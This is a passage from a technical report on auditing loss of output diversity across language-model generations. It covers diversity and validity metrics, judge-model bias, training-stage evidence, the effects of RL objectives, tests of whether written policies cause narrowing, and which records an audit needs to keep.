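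Answers can also converge on a wrong one. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, taking the most common of 16 answers to these questions made every model less accurate, because their answers had converged on the misconception. So an auditor has to check which answer is becoming more common.

### Diversity among valid outputs

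To separate fewer errors from a narrower range, an auditor can measure validity and diversity separately. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, define both for a question whose valid answers form a known set V:

validity = Σ p(y), summed over the answers y in V

diversity = exp(H(p̃)) / |V|

Here p̃ is the model's distribution over the valid answers alone, rescaled to sum to 1, H is its entropy, and |V| is the number of valid answers. The diversity score is 1 if the model gives every valid answer equally often. If nobody can list all the valid answers, the auditor can leave out the division and report the effective number.

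Suppose a question has six valid answers, and a model also gives eight wrong ones. Two possible successors are equally accurate:

| | Earlier model | Successor A | Successor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid answers | Six at 10% each | Six at 15.8% each | One at 75%, five at 4% each |
| Wrong answers, combined | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Effective number, all answers | 13.2 | 7.4 | 3.0 |
| Effective number, valid answers | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
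| Diversity score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

An audit of all answers would report narrowing in both successors, but only B has a narrower range of valid answers.

The post-training study similarly compared the loss of embedding diversity among all outputs with the loss among correct outputs, using tasks with checkable answers. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as format requirements, 83% of the loss remained among correct outputs, so removing outputs that broke the instructions explained only about a sixth of it. The share that remained was 57% to 64% in mathematics and, on two programming tests, 38% (MBPP) and under 10% (HumanEval). The calculation needs at least two correct outputs per prompt, so it provides little information about problems that only the later model can solve.

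Better answers and real narrowing can also occur together. On creative writing prompts, both final models beat the base model in more than 97% of comparisons, but the effective number of different stories among 16 samples (by the Vendi Score) fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. A judge model made those comparisons, so its biases may have contributed to the win rate.

### Counting only programs that run

Computer programs allow a check of validity that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, turned 108 competition problems into open-ended tasks by removing the goal. Each prompt described only the input format, an example input and a function to complete. The models wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input, and two programs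 counted as the same if their outputs matched on all of these inputs. One of the measures is

effective semantic diversity = number of different valid programs / number of programs generated

The study compared base models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families with post-trained versions. Models trained with RL scored 2.3 standard deviations below SFT models on embedding diversity but 2.5 above them on effective semantic diversity. Among valid programs, though, models trained on preferences (by DPO or RL) repeated themselves more than SFT models did. Their effective semantic diversity was higher because they wrote many more valid programs.

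For example, if 10 of a model's 32 programs work and all 10 behave differently, it scores 0.31. If its successor writes 30 working programs out of 32, with 15 different behaviors, it scores 0.47, although half of its working programs are repeats. Someone who can use all 32 attempts gets more variety from the successor. An audit should still report the two parts separately, because the combined score can rise while the range of valid outputs shrinks.

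Shypula's team also defined a version based on pairs of programs, which is less sensitive to the number of samples. The published formula counts a working program and a broken one as different, so a model that wrote 16 broken programs and 16 copies of one working program would score 0.52, while a model that wrote 32 copies of the working program would score zero. Removing invalid programs before forming the pairs avoids this problem.

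Running without errors is also a weak requirement, since a program that ignores its input and always returns zero would pass. In a separate test on 100 story prompts, a judge model rated quality, so those results do depend on that model's preferences.

### Combining quality and variety in NoveltyBench

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, built a benchmark of 1,100 prompts with many possible answers, such as "Tell me a riddle", and drew ten responses to each from 20 models. A classifier trained on hand-labelled pairs grouped responses that would give a user nothing new, and it agreed with people on 79% of test pairs. The number of groups is the "distinct" score. A second score, utility, also takes quality into account:

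utility = [(1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ)] × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × nᵢ × uᵢ, summed over responses i = 1 to k

Here k is 10, and p is the chance that the user asks for another response, which the researchers set at 0.8. The term nᵢ is 1 if response i is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one, and uᵢ is a quality rating from 1 to 10, produced by a reward model trained to predict which responses people prefer.

| Model | Distinct responses out of 10 | Utility |
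|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Llama-3.2-1B gave the most distinct responses of all 20 models but had lower utility than GPT-4o, so much of its variety was of little use. However, Gemma-2-2B had the highest utility and the second-highest distinct score. The repetition of larger models is therefore not simply a trade-off for better answers, at least as measured by the reward model's scores.

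The formula strongly favors variety. A set of ten copies of a perfect answer scores 2.24, while a set of ten different answers, each rated 3, scores 3. That may be reasonable for riddles, but it would be a poor way to score arithmetic.

### What should vary in each kind of task

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, divide tasks into eight categories according to which differences matter to users:

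| Kind of task | Example | What should vary |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
| Random choice | A roll of an imaginary die | The option |
| Problem with one solution | The number of divisors of 196 | The method |
| Open-ended problem or design | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The approach |
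| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Creative elements such as plot, setting and genre |
| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | The viewpoint |

If a model solves every mathematics problem correctly but always by the same method, it has lost variety in its methods, which counting final answers won't reveal. If its stories retell the same plot in new words, word-level measures will overstate their variety.

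In a small study, 11 people judged whether the two responses in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different. Judge models that used the taxonomy correlated with the majority verdict at 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.63 for vocabulary. The study left out mathematics problems because the participants lacked the background, so it doesn't test whether people notice a change of method.

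Assigning a prompt to a category can hide valid answers. The largest Spanish-speaking country is Mexico by population but Argentina by area. If later models stopped mentioning Argentina, an auditor who had categorized the question as having one correct answer would record an improvement. The auditor should therefore write down the accepted answers along with the category before seeing any results.

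Ignoring the categories can also do harm. When Jain and colleagues raised the temperature or asked for diversity in general terms, models gave an average of about two different answers to questions with only one correct answer. Training for diversity on every prompt could therefore raise a model's overall diversity score while causing it to make more mistakes.

### Incoherent text that looks diverse

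In the multilingual study by Davey and colleagues, 245 of the 253 pairs of models gave answers more alike than those of different people. The other eight pairs looked more diverse than people only because each included Gemma-3 270M or Qwen3 0.6B, two of the very small models that wrote incoherent text outside English.

This matters most when the baseline is an early generation that wrote a language badly. Its broken text inflates its measured diversity, so a fluent successor appears less diverse. A language identification program can catch some of these cases without judging quality, but it can't detect fluent nonsense.

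Incoherence didn't explain the whole pattern. The better a model translated into a language, the more alike its answers in that language were, relative to people's answers. This remained true after the researchers removed the 22 model-language pairs in which less than 80% of the text was in the right language. The study can't show whether greater skill caused the similarity or whether the lost variety was useful.

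### How quality filters can remove rare answers

An audit can count only good outputs, but for most open-ended tasks somebody has to decide which outputs are good. If the judge prefers typical answers, the filter will remove some of the rare outputs that the audit is meant to protect.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that human annotators tend to favor responses to which base models assign high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that predicted the annotators' choices perfectly would have the same bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and judge models had an 89.5% preference for structured responses and a 60.1% preference for verbose ones. A correct but unusual answer in a short, plain paragraph could therefore score poorly for its form alone. According to *One Bias After Another*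 (2026), reward models may also favor the familiar style of the models that wrote their training examples.

Jain's team found that the apparent loss of quality from greater diversity depends on how both are measured. GPT-4o's more diverse responses seemed much worse when a reward model rated quality and diversity was measured by vocabulary. The quality gap almost disappeared when judges rated quality with a checklist for each task and measured diversity by counting meaningful differences. Both measures changed at once, so the result doesn't isolate the reward model's effect.

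The most direct test found little sign that post-training makes models prefer predictable writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through post-training. The models' stories became more predictable, but when the models judged which of two stories was better, their preference for the more predictable one barely grew. The estimated increase was always below one percentage point, with an upper bound of about five points even for pairs that differed widely in predictability.

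That result is about a change during training, so a judge could still have had the preference from the start. The study covers only ten story prompts and small models, and it doesn't rule out a bias in other judges or on other tasks.

A judge that rejects unusual text may also be right. Nik Khah and Bahreini rated eight pairs of stories without knowing which story in each pair was more predictable. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the eight more predictable ones.

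How much a biased filter distorts an audit depends on which answers it rejects. Suppose rare answers make up 10% of a model's valid output, and the filter accepts 95% of common valid answers but only half of the rare ones. Rare answers then make up 5.5% of accepted output. If their true share falls to 5%, their measured share falls to 2.7%, so the audit still detects the halving, though it needs more samples.

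The result is much worse if the filter always rejects the same rare answers. Suppose there are ten rare answers at 1% each, and the filter accepts five and always rejects the other five. If the next generation loses exactly the rejected five, the measured share falls only from 5.5% to 5.2%.

Yue and A. (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found an extreme case of this kind in training. They used a judge model's verdicts to reward models for answering factual questions or admitting that they didn't know. One judge wrongly rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The trained model refused to answer 98% of new questions of that type, although it got 94% right when the researchers blocked "I don't know". Overall accuracy and refusal rates didn't reveal the loss. An auditor who filtered outputs with the same judge would also discard most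 of the earlier generation's correct answers to these questions, so the two generations could look alike.

Removing low-probability outputs is no safer. Banayeeanzade's team took possible next tokens from a model's ranked list, completed the text after each one and had a judge model rate the result. Valid and invalid continuations were mixed far down the list. Any cutoff strict enough to exclude most invalid continuations also excluded many valid ones.

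### Validity checks and human review

The first defense is to check answers without preference judgements wherever the task allows. Software can run a program, compare a mathematical result with the known answer, or look up a country in a list. An answer in the fixed human reference can count as valid after a check for errors, however rarely it occurs.

If an auditor must use a judge model, they can ask it whether a response is coherent and answers the question, instead of which of two responses is better. The wording of the question needs testing. Nik Khah and Bahreini had each judge compare stories with copies that had the words in random order. All seven judges reliably chose the real story when asked which was "better". When asked which was "more creative", all five post-trained judges failed to do so, and one picked the scrambled text 87% of the time.

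People can then review the rare answers that the filter rejects, mixed with some that it accepts, without any sign of which model generation produced each one. They should judge whether each answer is valid, not how much they like it, because annotators can also favor typical answers. Reviewers of answers that involve a dialect or specialised subject need to know that dialect or subject.

This review also gives estimates of how often the filter accepts valid answers of each kind. If it accepts half of the valid rare answers, dividing the number accepted by 0.5 gives the true number on average. No correction factor works for an answer the filter always rejects, so reviewers have to restore it by hand. Reporting diversity before and after filtering lets readers see how much the result depends on these decisions.

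### Medical advice that becomes more uniform

Even with a perfect validity check, it can be hard to tell whether narrowing is harmful. Suppose new medical guidance makes treatment A the standard for a condition and withdraws support for treatment D. Treatments B and C remain appropriate for small groups of patients who can't take A. Two generations of a model answer a general question about treatment, with these main recommendations:

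| | Earlier generation | Later generation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 96% |
| B | 15% | 3% |
| C | 5% | 1% |
| D | 20% | 0% |
| Effective number, all treatments | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Effective number, appropriate treatments | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Dropping D is an improvement by current guidance, even if D was a valid answer when the earlier generation came out. But the range of appropriate treatments narrowed too, and a higher effective number would not necessarily be better. Suppose 4% of patients need B or C. A model that recommended B or C in a random 4% of its answers would match that figure but still recommend A to 96% of the patients who need B or C.

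As in the earlier viola example, the auditor needs both a narrow probe and the general question. The narrow probe describes a patient who can't take A, perhaps because of kidney disease, and the auditor measures how often the model recommends B. If that rate falls from 95% to 60%, the later generation is worse for these patients, however good its general advice is. For the general question, the auditor counts how often the answer mentions B at all or asks about kidney disease.

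The result would be hardest to judge if the model still recommended B to 95% of the patients described as unable to take A, but mentioned it in only 10% of its general answers, down from 50%. The model could still recommend B when told about a patient's kidney disease, but a patient who doesn't know that the disease matters may never mention it. Zhang and colleagues note in their discussion of NoveltyBench that consistency is crucial in healthcare but can also impose a single view on users. Clinicians would have to decide whether the general answer must mention B every time, weighing the risk to patients like this against longer and possibly more confusing advice for everyone else.

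## Separating deliberate policy from collapse

The uniform medical advice in the last example could come from a developer who trained the model to recommend treatment A first, or from training data in which earlier models had already recommended A thousands of times. The answers would look the same, but the developer could fix the first case by withdrawing the rule, while fixing the second would require putting the vanished answers back into the training data.

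### Four causes and what each predicts

Most people who talk about model collapse mean collapse caused by AI text in the pretraining data. Developers also use synthetic data in post-training, where other models write the example answers. Both count as collapse because the model learns from the output of earlier models.

Fine-tuning and preference optimisation can also narrow output unintentionally, even if people wrote every example. For instance, raters may prefer familiar answers, or a reward may score one method higher than others. The fourth cause is written policy, which a developer can apply through training examples, a system prompt or an output filter.

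| Cause | Where narrowing first appears | Topics affected | Base-model probabilities | Recovery by prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI text in pretraining data | Base model | Many, especially those with much AI text online | Rare human answers become less likely than in the previous base model | Little, if the base model has lost the answer |
| Synthetic data in post-training | Usually SFT | Tasks for which other models wrote the examples | No change | Partial |
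| Unintended effects of post-training | SFT, DPO or RL | Many, especially open-ended tasks | No change | Partial |
| Written policy | Post-training or serving settings | Those the policy covers | No change | Good for defaults, poor for binding rules |

The base-model column separates the first cause from the others, because post-training can't affect a base model that already exists. Recovery by prompting is weaker evidence. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) cites verbalized sampling, a method that asks a model for several answers with their probabilities and that recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. A recovery that large shows that the model still has much of the range, but it doesn't distinguish synthetic data from a badly chosen reward as the cause.

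### The ChatGPT inference, premise by premise

Xylogiannopoulos and colleagues suggest that training on synthetic data from the web may explain why newer ChatGPT releases produce less varied text. In its simplest form, the argument is that diversity fell as AI text on the web increased, so recursive training caused the fall. This argument depends on several premises, some better supported than others.

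OpenAI's models narrowed in wording and one-word answers, though not in factual claims, and the web holds more AI text than it used to. Outsiders don't know how much of that text reached OpenAI's training sets. A model learns from the web as it was when the developer collected the data, and filtering may have removed some of the AI text.

To be attributed to collapse, a decline in diversity would also have to match the effects of recursive training. Sampling error removes rare outcomes first, and fresh human text slows that loss. Average similarity between texts depends mostly on common outcomes, so simple recursion should not cause a large early rise in it, though quality filters could speed up the loss.

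Finally, the argument holds only if nothing else changed, which is its least plausible premise. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list frequent changes that involve no announced pretraining run. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make its default personality more conversational. On 28 May, it updated GPT-5.5 Instant to give fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses. Either kind of change could make texts more or less alike.

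DeepSeek's models show how large such effects can be. In Parikh's census, diversity rose from 1.61 bits for v3-0324 to 3.23 bits for v3.2, without a separate pretraining run. That rise is about twice as large as the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1 Sol. DeepSeek produced v3.2 through continued training and a new RL recipe, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL. Both models or their predecessors were trained on synthetic reasoning data, so using such data doesn't determine how varied a model's outputs will be.

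If AI text on the web were the main cause of narrowing, models from developers who draw on the same web should narrow at about the same time. Instead, Claude's flagships became less conventional, and DeepSeek's scores rose and fell. This is only moderate evidence against the web explanation, because post-training could hide a loss of diversity in some lineages and exaggerate it in others.

### Evidence from individual training stages

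Some developers of open models publish a checkpoint after each training stage, so researchers can see at which stage the range of answers shrinks. Parikh gave the 96 census prompts to such checkpoints, drew 20 answers to each prompt, and scored them against the census models, so lower scores again mean more conventional answers.

| Average surprisal in bits | Base | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
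| OLMo 3.1 32B | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

SFT made the largest difference in all three, and Tülu 3 moved slightly back towards unusual answers afterwards. But part of SFT's effect comes from the model learning to answer questions. A base model continues text, so when asked to name a tree it may write something that isn't a tree. Such replies raise its surprisal without adding valid variety.

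*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* provides evidence on the role of the training data by comparing three lines of Olmo 3 models that start from the same base model. Think's SFT used about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's SFT used about 2.2 million examples from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. RL-Zero applied RL directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO. The table shows changes in embedding diversity, averaged over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's level.

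| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Instruct's SFT started from Think's fine-tuned model, so SFT on the broader data raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base model's level. This means fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model, and Think's large loss plausibly came from having few teachers. But the two datasets also differ in format and content, so the comparison can't establish that the number of teachers was responsible.

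Turning off Think's reasoning lowered accuracy but didn't restore diversity, so the loss of diversity is in the weights. However, Parikh found that most of the models tested gave less conventional one-word answers with reasoning off, so the Think result may not hold for every kind of output.

Other researchers place the main loss at DPO. Liu drew ten answers to each question in TruthfulQA and counted how often all ten fell into a single class. For a model line built on Mistral 7B, the rate was 0.0% in the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. This measure changes only when the last alternative disappears, so it is biased toward late stages. But entropy per token also fell more at DPO than at SFT, going from 1.175 in the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO, so the measure alone doesn't explain the disagreement with Parikh. The training recipe also matters, since the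 single-class rate for the finished Tülu 3 model was only 0.5%.

Model size can also change the stage at which most of the loss occurs. *Beyond Surface Alignment* measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens, while OLMo-2 models wrote stories. The branching factor fell by 42.3% at SFT and 20.5% at DPO in the 7-billion-parameter model, and by 14.9% and 25.6% in the 13-billion-parameter model. Locating a drop in SFT or DPO rules out AI text in pretraining as its source, but doesn't identify which post-training cause produced it.

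### Preferences already present in base models

Post-training may also bring out a preference that the base model already had. To test this, Parikh compared the probabilities that each base model gave to the other models' top answers, about six per category. The base models ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68% both before and after SFT, but SFT raised the favorite's share of the total probability given to these answers from 44% to 58%.

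Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, reached a similar conclusion by testing metaphors. Base models given the start of a sentence, such as "time is", produced varied images. The images converged when the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help." Llama 3.1 8B then compared time to a river in 87% of samples, while OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. A base model can therefore behave like a finished assistant without any post-training.

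The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about other topics. Although none of these used the images under study, the model strongly preferred one image for four of the five test topics. In further runs, the team added a single metaphor for each topic:

| Image in the added metaphor | Share of later answers that used it |
|---|---|
| Most common before | 48% to 92% |
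| Sixth most common before | 1% to 12% |
| Food image never used before | None learned it |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify existing preferences but not introduce new ones. But in their own results, five to seven copies of the same food metaphor were enough to make the model use it for time, so the conclusion applies only to isolated examples in a small dataset. A commercial dataset may contain millions of examples, and a teacher model that overproduces a metaphor could repeat it far more than seven times.

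The word "serendipity" may be an example of a preference that arrived with SFT. When asked to pick a word, the OLMo 3.1 32B base model never gave it in 199 answers, which is compatible with a true share of up to about 1.5%. After SFT, it was the most common answer, at 14%. Its share then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after RL. Parikh found the word in 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples, and a synthetic random-word tool in the data returned it more often than any other word. This suggests that the preference came from synthetic post-training data, but the evidence is only correlational.

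Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, studied random choices, such as picking a digit, with 100 different openings to the answer. In the base models of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, the probabilities of the digits varied greatly with the opening. After SFT, they were almost the same for every opening and close to the probabilities that one opening had produced in the base model. DPO and RL mostly shifted probability towards options that this earlier distribution already favored. Some resemblance to the base model is expected because the team looked for the closest match among 100 candidates, but that search doesn't explain the loss of variation between openings.

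None of these probes shows where the base model got its preference. It may have come from human writing, which has long compared time to a river, or from AI text, since the base models in the metaphor study all came out after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 converged with less prompting because its pretraining data contained more text that resembles an assistant's replies. An auditor could run the same prompts on a base model whose data end before ChatGPT's release. If that model prefers the river just as strongly, chatbot text isn't needed to explain the preference.

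Parikh's probe also compares only answers that finished models often give. To look for collapse, an auditor should add rare human answers and check whether their probabilities fall from one base model to the next.

### How reinforcement learning can favor a single answer

RL can narrow output without synthetic data or a policy. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model at the start of RL. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, analysed the distribution that this kind of training aims for:

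π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

Here π_ref(y) is the probability of output y in the reference model, R(y) is its reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. For two outputs a and b, this gives

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] × exp((R(a) − R(b))/β)

Suppose two riddles are equally likely at first and receive rewards of 1.00 and 0.99. With β = 0.1, the first ends up about 1.1 times as likely as the second. With β = 0.001, it ends up about 22,000 times as likely, so the second riddle almost disappears over a difference that no reader would notice.

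If two outputs have equal rewards, as two correct math solutions do, the exponential equals 1 and their probability ratio is the same as in the reference model. If SFT has left one method with 95% of the correct solutions and another with 5%, the target keeps that 19-to-1 ratio at any β. The RL objective therefore does nothing to reverse the narrowing from SFT. GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of good outputs that the reference model rarely produces, which improved both quality and diversity in their experiments.

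The formula doesn't cover RL without a penalty, which is what the Olmo 3 models received. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards one outcome to the usual goal of maximising average reward, and argues that the penalty only works against it. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 50% of the time, another correct answer 20% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average reward is 0.7. In the simplest version of RL, with one adjustable score per answer, each score changes in proportion to

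probability × (reward − average reward)

The first correct answer's score rises by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 units and the second's by 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the more common answer's lead grows even though both are equally good.

In practice, the strength of this pressure depends on the reward. Among the RL-Zero models, those rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, while those rewarded for working code kept 88%. The RL-Zero models were also much less accurate than the fully post-trained models, scoring 50% to 61% on GSM8K compared with 93% for Think.

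### Comparing topics that a policy covers with topics it doesn't

A written policy makes predictions that an auditor can test from outside, because it names topics and has a date. OpenAI publishes its policy as the Model Spec and announces revisions, including these:

| Date | Change | Expected effect on range |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Commitment to "intellectual freedom" | Wider on contested topics |
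| 27 October 2025 | Guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance on AI | Narrower on these topics |
| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 | Narrower for teenagers |
| 29 October 2026 | Removal of most detailed style guidance | Wider in style |

The first entry comes from OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, and the next two come from the release notes. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed the style guidance so that the form of an answer could adapt to each user's language, culture and preferences. Answers could then vary more between users while repeated answers to one user stay the same, and an audit from a single blank account would miss this effect.

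To test whether a policy caused narrowing, the auditor compares the change in modal share on the topics it covers with the change on similar topics it doesn't cover. For the October 2025 revision, the first group could be requests from people who feel isolated, and the second could be requests for practical advice about moving house. People or a checked judge model sort the replies by their main recommendation. Two possible results are:

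| | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result 1: covered topics | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Result 1: other topics | 41% | 43% | 2 points |
| Result 2: covered topics | 40% | 52% | 12 points |
| Result 2: other topics | 41% | 52% | 11 points |

In the first result, the covered topics rose by 18 points more than the others, so the policy is the more likely cause. In the second, the difference is only 1 point, which suggests that something affected both groups. If each group has 30 prompts and the rise varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the difference is 15 × √(2/30), or 3.9 points. The 95% intervals are about 10 to 26 points for the first result and −7 to 9 points for the second.

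The groups should start with similar modal shares, since a share of 95% can rise by only 5 points. Other causes of lost diversity should also affect the groups equally. Even without a written policy, diversity can fall more on some topics than on others. The Think model's diversity, for example, fell by 62% on average but by 78% on a set of conversations about values. An auditor who attributed all of the extra drop to a policy on contested topics could be wrong.

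Evaluators can check this by repeating the comparison on two releases from before the policy. If replies on the covered topics were already narrowing faster than replies on other topics, the excess narrowing after the policy is weaker evidence that the policy caused it. The direction of the change also matters. Guidance against emotional reliance should make more replies encourage contact with friends or family. If the replies had instead converged on advice to keep talking to the chatbot, the policy would be a poor explanation.

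The principles for teenagers allow a closer comparison, because the auditor can send the same model the same question with a stated age of 15 or 35. If the answers narrow more for the 15-year-old, the difference is hard to attribute to pretraining data. It could still come from older rules about minors, so the auditor needs to compare the results with earlier releases here too.

Policies also differ in whether a user can override them. OpenAI's release notes describe an order of authority from root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation, down to guidelines. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* explains that users can explicitly override user-level principles and that context alone can displace a guideline. The section on emotional reliance is a root rule, so asking for a different answer should have little effect, whereas a preference for short paragraphs should disappear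 on request. If a simple prompt overrides a supposed root rule, either the model hasn't learned the rule well or something else caused the narrowing.

A model's behavior can change before or after the related policy is published. OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress on 3 October 2025, more than three weeks before it published the related guidance. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the October 2026 revision. The auditor should therefore test releases from before and after the policy date to find the one where the answers changed.

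Even a perfect comparison can only rule out policies limited to the covered topics. A rule about tone or length could produce nearly equal rises, such as 12 and 11 points, across covered and uncovered topics. An unpublished decision could do the same, since developers don't announce every instruction they give a model.

### Harm from deliberate restrictions

A restriction that a developer chose deliberately may still not be good for users. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists among its goals both preventing serious harm and protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. These goals can conflict. For example, a standard referral to a doctor may lower a company's legal risk while giving less help to someone who can't get an appointment.

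A rule can also have a good purpose and still fail people with unusual needs. Under the principles for teenagers, the model should not participate in substance misuse. Suppose a model applied this rule by giving the same referral in response to every question about drugs, including one from a 16-year-old whose friend has become hard to wake. It would leave out the urgent advice to call an ambulance. The same principles call for early intervention when there is a credible risk, so the omission would be a failure to apply the policy, not its intended result. Whether or not an omission is intended, the auditor should test such cases with narrow probes and judge the answers by their effect on the person asking.

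### How a policy can turn into collapse

A restriction can outlast the decision behind it if the restricted answers enter later training data. Suppose a model gives a standard answer 40% of the time and a new policy raises this to 90%. If 30% of the text on that topic in the next pretraining set comes from this model, and the standard answer has a 40% share in the rest, its overall share is

0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 90% = 55%

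A base model that reproduces those frequencies gives the standard answer 55% of the time. If another round adds the policy's output in the same proportion, the share rises to about 66%. While the policy is in force, users still get the standard answer 90% of the time in every release, so an audit of the finished models shows no change. The shift in the base model becomes visible only when the developer withdraws the policy and the share doesn't return to 40%.

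At that point the narrowing has two causes. The developer chose the original rule, but the narrowing that remains is collapse, because the model learned it from an earlier model's output. The topic comparison would still point to policy, because the affected topics are the ones the old rule covered.

Restrictions can pass between developers in the same way. Some of Olmo 3 Instruct's training examples came from GPT models, whose answers may reflect OpenAI's rules. If the Instruct model learned such a rule, its developers might never have chosen it, and their own published policy would not explain it.

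OpenAI's removal of style guidance in October 2026 offers a natural test. If later models still write in a uniform style, the cause could be inherited training data or slow implementation of the change, and the two would be hard to tell apart without the base models.

### Experiments that would settle the cause

A developer can separate the causes with ablations, which are pairs of training runs that differ in one ingredient:

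| Possible cause | What should differ between the two runs |
|---|---|
| AI text in pretraining | Pretraining text with or without AI-written pages, with equal size and topic mix |
| Synthetic post-training data | Human-written or model-written answers to the same SFT prompts |
| Preference optimisation or RL | The usual objective or one that protects diversity, from the same checkpoint |
| Written policy | Training examples with or without those that teach the rule |

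A developer can test the effect of a policy in a system prompt just by removing the prompt. To test the preference for "serendipity", Parikh proposes fine-tuning an open base model with and without the synthetic examples that contain the word. If both versions favor it, those examples weren't necessary to produce the preference.

Pretraining ablations take the most compute and are the hardest to control, because detectors miss some AI text and remove some human text. A first step that takes less compute is to apply the old post-training recipe to the new base model. Suppose the old release has an effective number of 5.0 and the new one 4.0. If the new base with the old recipe scores 4.9, the new recipe accounts for most of the fall. If it scores 4.1, the new base accounts for most of it. That still wouldn't prove that AI text was the cause, since the new base may also differ in size, human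 sources and training length. Each combination needs several runs, because training runs can differ by chance.

Outside auditors can run these experiments only on open models. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of advice from language models, does not attribute causes for proprietary models because that requires base checkpoints that vendors don't release. Small open models are an imperfect substitute. The two sizes of OLMo-2 lost most of their range at different stages, so even a clear ablation result may not apply to a larger model.

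## Carrying out an audit: records, access and a worked example

An auditor can test these causes only if someone kept the necessary material from earlier releases. Once a provider withdraws a model, outsiders can't run new prompts on it, so a missing record may leave a permanent gap in the series.

### What to store at each release

| Record | What nobody can find out later without it |
|---|---|
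| Exact prompts, including any system prompt and chat template | Whether a change in wording caused the difference |
| Every raw output, including refusals and failed replies | How the old release scores on a new measure |
| Date of each request | Whether a change coincided with an update or a policy |
| Model identifier, host and version of the provider's interface (API) | Which model gave the answers |
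| Sampling and reasoning settings, with token counts | Whether the settings or the model changed |
| Instrument versions and anchor results | Whether the scoring changed |
| Weights | How the old release would answer a new prompt |
| Base model and checkpoint after each training stage | At which stage the range fell |

Raw outputs are the most useful records an outsider can collect. Parikh used stored answers to test whether the census rankings depended on the choice of comparison models, without sending any new requests. Storing answers takes little space, since 100,000 answers of 2 kilobytes each take up only 200 megabytes. Other records, such as token counts, are easy to overlook. Parikh began logging token counts in late September 2026, so there is no record of how much the models reasoned in the July runs.

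A model's name may not identify its exact version. When OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna in August 2026, the July versions remained in use in some products, and the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) distinguishes them by month. An auditor can therefore also store a behavioral fingerprint. Dai and Fan found that a model can be identified by its limit for counting identical items and its errors just beyond that limit. Claude Fable 5 counted reliably up to 317 items and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 89, so a silent switch between them would be easy to notice. The auditor has to reuse the exact same string of items, because changing the symbol between items lowered one model's limit from 89 to 19. A single measurement of the limit can also be off by 20% to 30%, which makes the test unreliable for models with similar limits.

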